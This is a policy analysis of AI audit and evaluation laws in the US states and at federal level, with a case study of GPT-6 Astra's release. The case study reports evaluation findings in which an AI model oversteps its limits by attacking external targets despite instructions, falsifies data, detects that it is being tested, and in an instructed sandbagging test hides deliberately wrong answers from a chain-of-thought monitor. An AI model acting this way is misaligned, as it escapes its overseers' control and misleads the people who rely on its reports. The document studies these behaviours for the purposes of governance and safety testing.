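AB 1405 places its mandatory requirements on auditors. According to the official digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, unregistered people may not offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The state can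 remove auditors who break the rules and refer them to the attorney general. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the requirements.

SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. If the same definition applies under AB 1405, a firm checking whether Alder followed its framework would have to register, but a laboratory testing whether Alder's model helps with pathogens might not.

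The two laws may prepare the way for mandatory audits. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and saw the laws as a first step towards auditing requirements. On the present timetable, California will have criteria for evaluators in 2028 and a register of auditors in 2029, just before the audits that it dropped from SB 53 would have begun. By then it should be much harder to argue that nobody is qualified to do the work, particularly as Illinois's audits are due to start in 2028.

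## New York's RAISE Act and the laws that go on to require audits

From 1 January 2027, New York will require large frontier developers to report how involved third-party evaluators were with each new model, as California already does. New York is also setting up an office that can write rules, so its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act could become more demanding without a new vote in the legislature.

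### The version that takes effect

Many summaries describe an earlier version of the Act that will never apply. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. She complained in a memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, which she signed on 27 March 2026, follows California's SB 53 closely.

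Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. Their thresholds for size and computing power are also much the same, so both laws should apply to the same companies.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California generally gives them 15 days. The shorter deadline does little for outside testing. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count as an incident, but not if it does so in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. If an evaluator elicits such deception in one of these tests, the developer doesn't have to report it within 72 hours, even though the finding is important.

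Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 set these limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. A repeat offender can still be fined up to three times as much per violation as in California, but $3 million is a small sum for a large developer.

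### What the new office could ask about evaluators

The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates New York's banks and insurers. Large developers must register with the office, so it should at least know which companies it supervises. It can also adopt any rules it needs to implement the Act. In California, the attorney general can sue over a misleading report, but requiring developers to publish fuller reports would probably take a new law.

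The office could start by defining the "extent" of evaluators' involvement. A developer might then have to state how many days each evaluator had, whether the evaluator could use a helpful-only version, and whether a contract restricted what it could publish. California's legislature considered similar disclosures in 2025 and dropped them. Large developers usually publish one global report per model, so readers everywhere could see the disclosures New York required.

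Developers would probably object that the legislature amended the Act to match California's law, and that a longer list of disclosures would defeat that purpose. This argument is serious, but Hochul's complaint was about vagueness, and a rule that explains one vague word makes the duty more specific. The office would have a much weaker case for a rule forcing developers to hire evaluators, because nothing in the Act requires an outside test.

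Even without a new rule, the office can compare the reports it receives and ask a company why its evaluators had so little time. A company that expects to deal with the same officials every year has some reason to answer. But the office could decide that California's wording is enough, and New Yorkers would then learn no more than Californians do.

### How New York lost its audits

As introduced in early 2025, the RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. The legislature removed this requirement before passing the bill that June, about six months before Hochul signed it.

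Her negotiations weakened other parts of the bill. They lowered the fines and removed the requirement that developers publish their safety plans before releasing a model. The earlier bill had also given the state attorney general access to the unredacted plans, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under the final Act, developers send their reports to the new office instead.

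California dropped its own audit requirement in September 2025. As a result, under both states' laws, nobody outside a company routinely checks whether its disclosures are true.

### Illinois requires a yearly audit

Illinois was the first state to require an independent audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Large frontier developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Most of the Act applies from 1 January 2027 and the audit duty from 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

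The rest of the Act largely copies the California and New York laws. A developer's framework must cover third-party evaluations and the risks of using its models internally, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Developers must also regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of how they assessed the risks of internal use. An auditor should therefore be able to check whether a company assessed an unreleased model, the kind with which the Hugging Face incident began.

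The Act regulates the auditor's access, the audit report, how long developers must keep records and what they publish. These rules will heavily affect how much the audits reveal. An auditor has a fair chance of noticing that a promised test never took place if they can interview engineers and search internal records, but probably not if they receive only documents prepared by the company's lawyers.

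### Why an audit is not a test of the model

Alder, the imaginary company from the discussion of SB 53, skipped the outside biological test that it promised in its framework. An auditor in Illinois would ask for the contract, the dates and the evaluator's report, and Alder would have nothing to show her. But she would not learn whether Alder's model can help someone build a biological weapon, because her audit covers the company's conduct, not the model's abilities.

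An evaluator who tested that model could find the dangerous ability, but he would probably not find out that Alder had skipped the same test for its previous model, or that its engineers were using a more capable model internally. He might also never learn what Alder did with his results.

Birch, which promised only tests by its own staff, could pass the audit even if those tests were poor, as long as its staff ran them as its framework described. Audits may also give companies another reason to promise little, because they make broken promises easier to discover. A state that wants audits to improve safety therefore also needs a minimum standard for what a framework contains.

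Yearly audits also come late. If Alder releases a model in February 2028, the auditor might not examine that release until the following winter, when a newer model may have replaced it. The auditor can still make Alder less likely to skip the next test, and can check whether the company described its evaluators truthfully in its transparency report, which California has no routine way to do.

### The executive order against state AI laws

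President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, the same month that Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to fight state AI laws, and it barred states whose AI laws count as "onerous" from part of a federal broadband fund, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

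The order did not cancel any state law. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that the president has no authority to do so. The task force has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or with federal law. This looks difficult for a duty to disclose the role of evaluators, because Congress has passed no law on the subject. However, a developer might argue that the state is compelling it to speak.

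By May 2026 the Justice Department had set up the task force, but the Commerce Department's review of state laws had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

Federal pressure can still work without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. In February the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. New York and Illinois went ahead regardless, so the pressure seems to work better on some states than others.

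### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Congress could override state laws much more securely than the president can. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models. In return, large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months to check whether they were following their safety plans. Both provisions would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

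The House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft within hours, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes. Twelve days later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze. They feared that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge a wide range of state laws in court.

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning third-party audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risks. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The ban covers much less than the June draft did, but it has no expiry date.

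Section 9(b) covers almost everything that SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 require concerning outsiders. The ban on enforcing such laws suggests that the section reaches duties already in force, though a state might argue that those duties are not "new". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) also names all three laws as targets. California's AB 1405 has a better chance of surviving because its requirements fall mainly on auditors.

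The usual argument for a single federal law, that companies cannot follow 50 different sets of rules, has some force for AI law in general but is weaker for frontier models. Matt Schruers, who leads the technology trade group CCIA, told a panel on 1 December that states might define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules weigh most heavily on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But for frontier models, the three states use nearly the same template and put their main duties on very large companies.

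### What the federal audits would require

The FRONTIER Act would replace the state duties with a yearly compliance audit and a separate, continuing assessment of whether a developer's precautions are good enough. The table compares both with Illinois's audit.

| | Illinois audit | Federal compliance audit | Federal assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the developer comply? | Does the developer follow its own framework? | Are its framework and safeguards adequate? |
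| Developers covered | Annual revenue above $500 million | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Who does it | Independent third party | Third party with expertise in frontier model safety | Organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Report at least every six months |
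| Start | 1 January 2028 | One year after enactment | One year after the first licence for an organisation able to take on the work |

All three also apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The federal revenue threshold for compliance audits is low enough to include a heavily funded company that has barely started selling products, while the state laws would not cover it until its revenue passed $500 million.

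Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a compliance auditor must have timely access to all records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict the auditor's notes. The auditor reports on whether the developer substantially followed its framework, where it departed from the framework, and how well its internal controls work. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

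The developer and the compliance auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The bill doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a joint business group like the one Anthropic has with Accenture would. An auditor that earns most of its income from one developer might also have a financial interest in it.

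The assessment for very large developers comes closer to a judgment on the models themselves. The licensed organisation must decide whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. This standard is awkward for a technical evaluator because testing can show how much a model helps with a pathogen, but not how much a possible new medicine is worth. A developer with a very useful model could also argue that its benefits justify considerable risk.

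The bill does not explicitly require the assessor to test a model, or the developer to provide a helpful-only version. Model tests seem likely, because an applicant for an assessor's licence must describe the benchmarks and methods it would use, and the developer must give the assessor the "systems" it reasonably needs. But an assessor could perhaps satisfy the bill with documents and interviews. Section 9 explicitly mentions access to models and their weights among the things states may no longer demand, so the drafters could have used the same words for the federal assessor.

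The assessor would have more protection from the developer than most private evaluators have now. It sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften the findings first. It must describe any material limit on its access. The developer still chooses and hires the assessor, but the department can order a further assessment to verify the findings. The department can also revoke the licence of an organisation whose approved models turn out to be inadequately protected.

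If the assessor found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the assessor would have to notify the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. No other American regime described here links a private evaluator's findings so directly to a power to stop a model. The bill would also make this process the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A sudden order like the one against Claude Fable 5 would then need a written justification within weeks, unless the government relied on other grounds.

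The penalty for missing an audit would also be far higher than under state law, because the maximum fine of $1 million applies to each day of a violation. A company that went 100 days without a required audit could owe $100 million.

Other sections deal more directly with outside tests. A developer's framework must describe how it uses a third party to assess its risks and safeguards, and the Commerce Department must set minimum requirements for that part of the framework. The department could therefore require outside tests of a certain depth, which neither California nor New York does. Every frontier model developer, large or small, would also have to report how much third parties took part in assessing the model.

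The bill would therefore replace a state audit duty with a stronger federal one. If Congress passed it at the end of December 2026, the first federal compliance audits would be due at about the same time as the first ones in Illinois. The timing is worse for safety frameworks, because the bill does not delay its ban on state laws but would give developers a year to adopt a federal framework. For much of 2027, Alder could probably break a promise of outside testing without violating state or federal law.

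### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Congress had not passed it by early December. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

Trahan has already changed her position on state laws. On 19 November she published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", meaning it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had not released the full text by the end of the month. The revised bill would also require audits and disclosures about AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.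 Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

A federal floor would be better for outside evaluation than section 9(b), because New York's office could still write more demanding disclosure rules and California could bring back its audits. But someone would have to decide which laws are stricter. Illinois's audit might cover a company that spends too little for the federal rules to apply, while the federal audit might give the auditor better access. If courts compared whole laws, Illinois could lose its audit even for companies that didn't have to undergo a federal one. Comparing the laws duty by duty would avoid this, but companies would then have to follow both sets of rules.

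Obernolte hopes to pass a bill before the Republicans lose their House majority in January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The newspaper describes a bill that would establish CAISI in law and give it $100 million a year, which matches the June draft more closely than the FRONTIER Act. Neither bill seems likely to pass in time, because only weeks remain and the two sponsors apparently disagree over state laws.

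Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Ted Lieu, who is joining the House Democratic leadership, is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he also wants a federal minimum standard and would reject a law that prevented states from going further. But Democrats will be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so they will need Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Developers should probably prepare for New York's disclosures in January 2027 and Illinois's audits a year later.

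## The regimes compared on one release: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. A limited group of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had classed it as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards.

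Five of the six regimes compared here already applied to OpenAI. New York's RAISE Act would have applied too if the release had come four months later.

### Who tested Astra

Most of what is public about the outside tests comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on release day. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter summary with the same date, mentions external jailbreak testing but names no evaluator. The card describes these tests before release:

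- UK AISI tested whether Astra stays within the limits of its task, whether it sabotages AI safety research, and whether its reasoning is easy to monitor. The institute could read the raw chain of thought. It had "a limited amount of testing time", but OpenAI does not give the number of days.
- Apollo Research looked for strategic deception and sabotage in a near-final version. It had three days, and could see the chain of thought on two of them.
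- SecureBio tested biological capabilities on a pre-release version and a helpful-only version, with the production filters off. It also tested two versions with safeguards on. OpenAI doesn't state how long it had.
- Irregular, a security company, tested cyber capabilities. OpenAI gives neither the version nor the duration.
- Gray Swan, which builds automated attack tools, tried to hijack a version with safeguards on by hiding instructions in the material it was working with. Its benchmark has 1,810 such attacks.
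- Four private firms, which OpenAI does not name, searched for jailbreaks. Their access showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, something ordinary customers cannot see.

The ARC Prize Foundation also ran its own benchmark on Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, but that benchmark measures general ability rather than danger.

OpenAI's own tests of Astra's cyber capabilities had more alarming results than the outside tests. Irregular, an outside evaluator, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, although Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI's staff had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it broke into the browser in 41 hours in total and the operating system in less than 12. OpenAI let Astra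 use up to 64 helper agents at once, while the amount of computing power Irregular had is not public. The targets also differed, so the results don't necessarily conflict. But an outside evaluator with fewer resources than the developer can easily underestimate a model.

The outside evidence about Astra's behaviour was more worrying than OpenAI's own. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol extremely hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding test system. Sol attacked those targets in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra never did. On release day, OpenAI said Astra was better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. UK AISI also set hard hacking tasks, but the tempting targets in its simulations were external software projects on an imitation of the internet. On 28 September, it reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in these simulations more often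 than previous OpenAI models. Astra occasionally did so even after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to put the internet clearly out of bounds.

Both results can be right, since a model may stay within one kind of boundary and cross another. UK AISI's main caveat is that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) notes that the filters designed to block such attacks were also off. The system card had already disclosed the attacks on 3 September, but it didn't compare their frequency with that of older models. That comparison, the part least favourable to OpenAI's claim, came 25 days later.

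In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Astra also voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning effort the evaluators set. Because of this suspicion and the limited time for testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

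UK AISI published another cyber test on 1 December. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a hardened simulated company network in every run they completed, while Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The safeguards were off, and there was no security team to respond to the attack. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. It isn't clear whether the institute ran GPT-6 Astra on this network before or after the model's release, but it published the result almost three months after the release.

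### What each regime asked for

Under the EU Code, OpenAI needed an independent outside test for each systemic risk before releasing Astra in the EU, unless an exception applied. The outside tests described in the system card fit much of this requirement. SecureBio tested biology, Irregular tested cyberattacks, and UK AISI and Apollo tested behaviour relevant to loss of control. OpenAI describes no outside test of harmful manipulation, or of help with chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

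This doesn't show a breach. For manipulation, OpenAI may have judged Astra similarly safe to an older model, failed to find an evaluator, or used one that the card leaves out. The "similarly safe" exception could hardly apply to cyberattacks, since OpenAI placed Astra in a higher category than any earlier model.

Apollo's three days are far short of the 20 business days that the Code gives as an example, but the 20 days include design and analysis, and Apollo may have prepared before it received the model. The AI Office can check this in the Model Report, but outsiders can't. If Astra went on sale in the EU on 3 September, the report was due that day, or by 24 September if OpenAI qualified for the extension. Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI has given enough independent evaluators free access since the release.

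The Seoul commitments were easier to meet. OpenAI promised external red-teaming for severe and novel threats, and the public record shows that it arranged a good deal of this testing and explained what part outsiders played. OpenAI reports that the four private firms found no jailbreak that met its criteria, which require a jailbreak to get around its policies and leave the model capable enough to be useful. These criteria are reasonable, but how OpenAI judged the results is still the weak point, because outsiders don't know what the firms found that fell short of the criteria.

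Under its arrangement with OpenAI, UK AISI tested Astra before release but did not have time to finish. It could not complete its tests of how well monitors would catch Astra during long tasks with tools, and on release day it was still running follow-up experiments on the simulated attacks. The card includes no UK AISI results on cyber capability, although that was the risk OpenAI had just rated Critical. The terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI gave the institute less time than it had promised, or whether the institute's findings changed the release.

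There is even less evidence about CAISI, which OpenAI's accounts of outside evaluation in the card do not mention. Any tests might have been classified, or OpenAI might have left them out at the government's request. The only evidence of testing is indirect. A senior American official described a policy in September under which the US government tests new models before UK AISI does. If OpenAI followed it, a US agency had already tested Astra by the time UK AISI did. Neither CAISI nor OpenAI has confirmed this in the documents on the release.

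California's SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a summary of how far third-party evaluators were involved by the time it deployed the model. OpenAI published the card on the day the first organisations got the model, and it gave much more detail than the law requires. The card named five evaluators and, in several cases, described the version they tested. It mostly omitted durations, which the law allows. The attorney general would need internal records to find out whether OpenAI also kept every promise in its frontier AI framework.

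The same card would presumably have satisfied the RAISE Act, which would have required the same kind of report. The difference is that New York's new office could have asked OpenAI why Apollo had only three days. UK AISI's findings would probably not have triggered New York's 72-hour incident deadline, because the attacks happened in simulations built to elicit them.

### The six regimes side by side

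| Regime | Depth | Timing | Who chooses the evaluator | Who sees the results | Sanction for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Adequate access, with helpful-only version, chain of thought and internals as appropriate | Before release; separate access afterwards | Developer, among qualified independent evaluators | AI Office; public only if a summary is necessary | Fine of up to 3% of turnover if the Commission proves a breach of the AI Act |
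| Seoul commitments | Not specified | Risk assessment before deployment; no date for outside red-teaming | Developer | Developer; public learns how, if at all, outsiders take part | Bad publicity |
| UK AISI arrangement | Unpublished | Before and after release, no known minimum | The institute tests the model itself | Institute, developer and government; public if the institute publishes | None |
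| CAISI agreement | Often a version with fewer safeguards | Before and after release, no known minimum | CAISI, with help from other agencies | CAISI, developer and other agencies; public rarely | None in the agreement |
| SB 53 | No test required | Report before or at deployment | Developer, if it uses one | Public gets a summary | None for having no test; up to $1 million for a false report or a broken framework |
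| RAISE Act, from 2027 | No test required | Report before or at deployment | Developer, if it uses one | Public gets a summary; state office can ask for more | None for having no test; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

The EU Code's text goes further than OpenAI's practice on depth of access. The Code lists activations and gradients as things evaluators may need, but OpenAI describes no outside test of Astra that used them. The chain of thought might have been an adequate substitute for an earlier model, but it is a worse one for Astra. UK AISI found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its chain of thought in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. Astra could also solve much harder maths problems without writing down any reasoning.

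In a more direct test, OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the test doesn't show that it would do this unprompted. But OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it tried, and it wants ways to check alignment that don't rely only on the chain of thought.

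For Astra, the Code's rule on guarding against deceptive models is therefore a fairly strong argument for giving evaluators access to the model's internals. OpenAI already uses activations in its own filters, and Goodfire has worked on reading activations at the company since November. This would weaken any objection from OpenAI that such research is still immature.

The timing column does not show how little testing can fit in before a release. In UK AISI's December test, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours. An evaluator with Apollo's three days could have started several runs at once, but would not have had time to discover a fault in the set-up, fix it and start again. UK AISI's set-up did have a fault, and the institute published its results with a warning. As models become able to work alone for days, a testing period that was long enough for a chatbot becomes too short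 for an agent.

The choice of evaluator matters less than it seems to, because the developer also controls the test conditions. UK AISI designs its own tests, but OpenAI decided which version of the model it received and when. The institute's interface did not reliably return summaries of Astra's reasoning, and up to 80% were missing in long simulated cyber tasks. Apollo could not see Sol's chain of thought and had to compare Astra's suspicions with those of the older GPT-5.5. Nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to weaken either evaluation. OpenAI describes the four unnamed firms as longstanding partners. That history helps them understand its safeguards, but outsiders cannot judge whether they depend on its fees.

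No known rule obliges UK AISI to publish anything, but its two reports gave the public more information about Astra than any law required. Ministers still tend to see results before the public does. The prime minister received the findings of the December test before his speech on AI control, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. By then GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks. OpenAI says the institute had tested a pre-release version.

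The sanctions column understates the US government's power, because the government can impose export controls like those on Claude Fable 5 outside CAISI's agreement, whether or not a developer cooperates with testing.

### If OpenAI had refused all outside testing

Suppose OpenAI had turned away every outside evaluator and released Astra on the same day. UK AISI and CAISI would probably have noticed first, because OpenAI had announced the model in advance and both institutes expect to test its major models. Neither could have required OpenAI to hand over the model. UK AISI could have complained to ministers or told a parliamentary committee, as its director did that month about Claude Mythos 5.1. American officials had more ways to apply pressure, from federal contracts to the threat of an export order. The public might have heard nothing at this stage.

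California's SB 53 would have required OpenAI to tell the public, on or before 3 September, that no third-party evaluators had taken part. OpenAI could not have been fined for the refusal itself, but it might have been fined for breaking its own framework, in which it promises to work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible". This wording usually protects the company, but here the state would have had a good case because SecureBio, Irregular and UK AISI had all evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI would have had to explain why they were no longer available or why another test was not feasible. The penalty would still have been small, and any lawsuit would have come after the release.

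The European AI Office should also have known this on release day, since even an interim Model Report has to state whether outside input informed the decision. By 24 September at the latest, OpenAI would have had to justify having no evaluator, and it could not credibly have claimed either exception for cyberattacks. The timing would have been bad for OpenAI, because the AI Office had sent out its first information requests, which included questions about external evaluation, only ten days before the release.

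A fine would still have been a distant prospect, because the Commission would have had to show that OpenAI's own tests fell short of the AI Act. OpenAI had tested Astra extensively, and its own staff had found the most alarming cyber results, so it would have had a respectable defence. More likely, OpenAI would have agreed under pressure to a late outside test by early December.

Under the Seoul commitments, journalists and politicians would have had a promise to quote. With the admission that SB 53 requires, they would not have needed months of questions, as they did over Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the RAISE Act had been in force, New York's office would have learned of the refusal on the same day and could have questioned OpenAI, but it could not have ordered a test.

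OpenAI's refusal alone would not have given anyone the power to stop the release. The Commission's emergency measures and the US government's export controls might have blocked it, but both require a reason to believe the model is dangerous, which OpenAI had itself supplied by rating Astra Critical. The refusal would have made it harder for officials to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, which might have made them more cautious or left them with no evidence to act on.

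A partial refusal is more realistic, and outsiders would find it much harder to notice. OpenAI could have kept SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan and the four private firms, and turned away only UK AISI and Apollo. It could then have published a truthful card with a long list of outside tests, which would probably have satisfied SB 53 and the Seoul commitments. UK AISI might have protested. The AI Office could have seen from the Model Report that nobody outside OpenAI had tested for loss of control. Other readers would have seen OpenAI's result that Astra never attacked the planted targets, but not the simulations in which it attacked others more often than its predecessors did.
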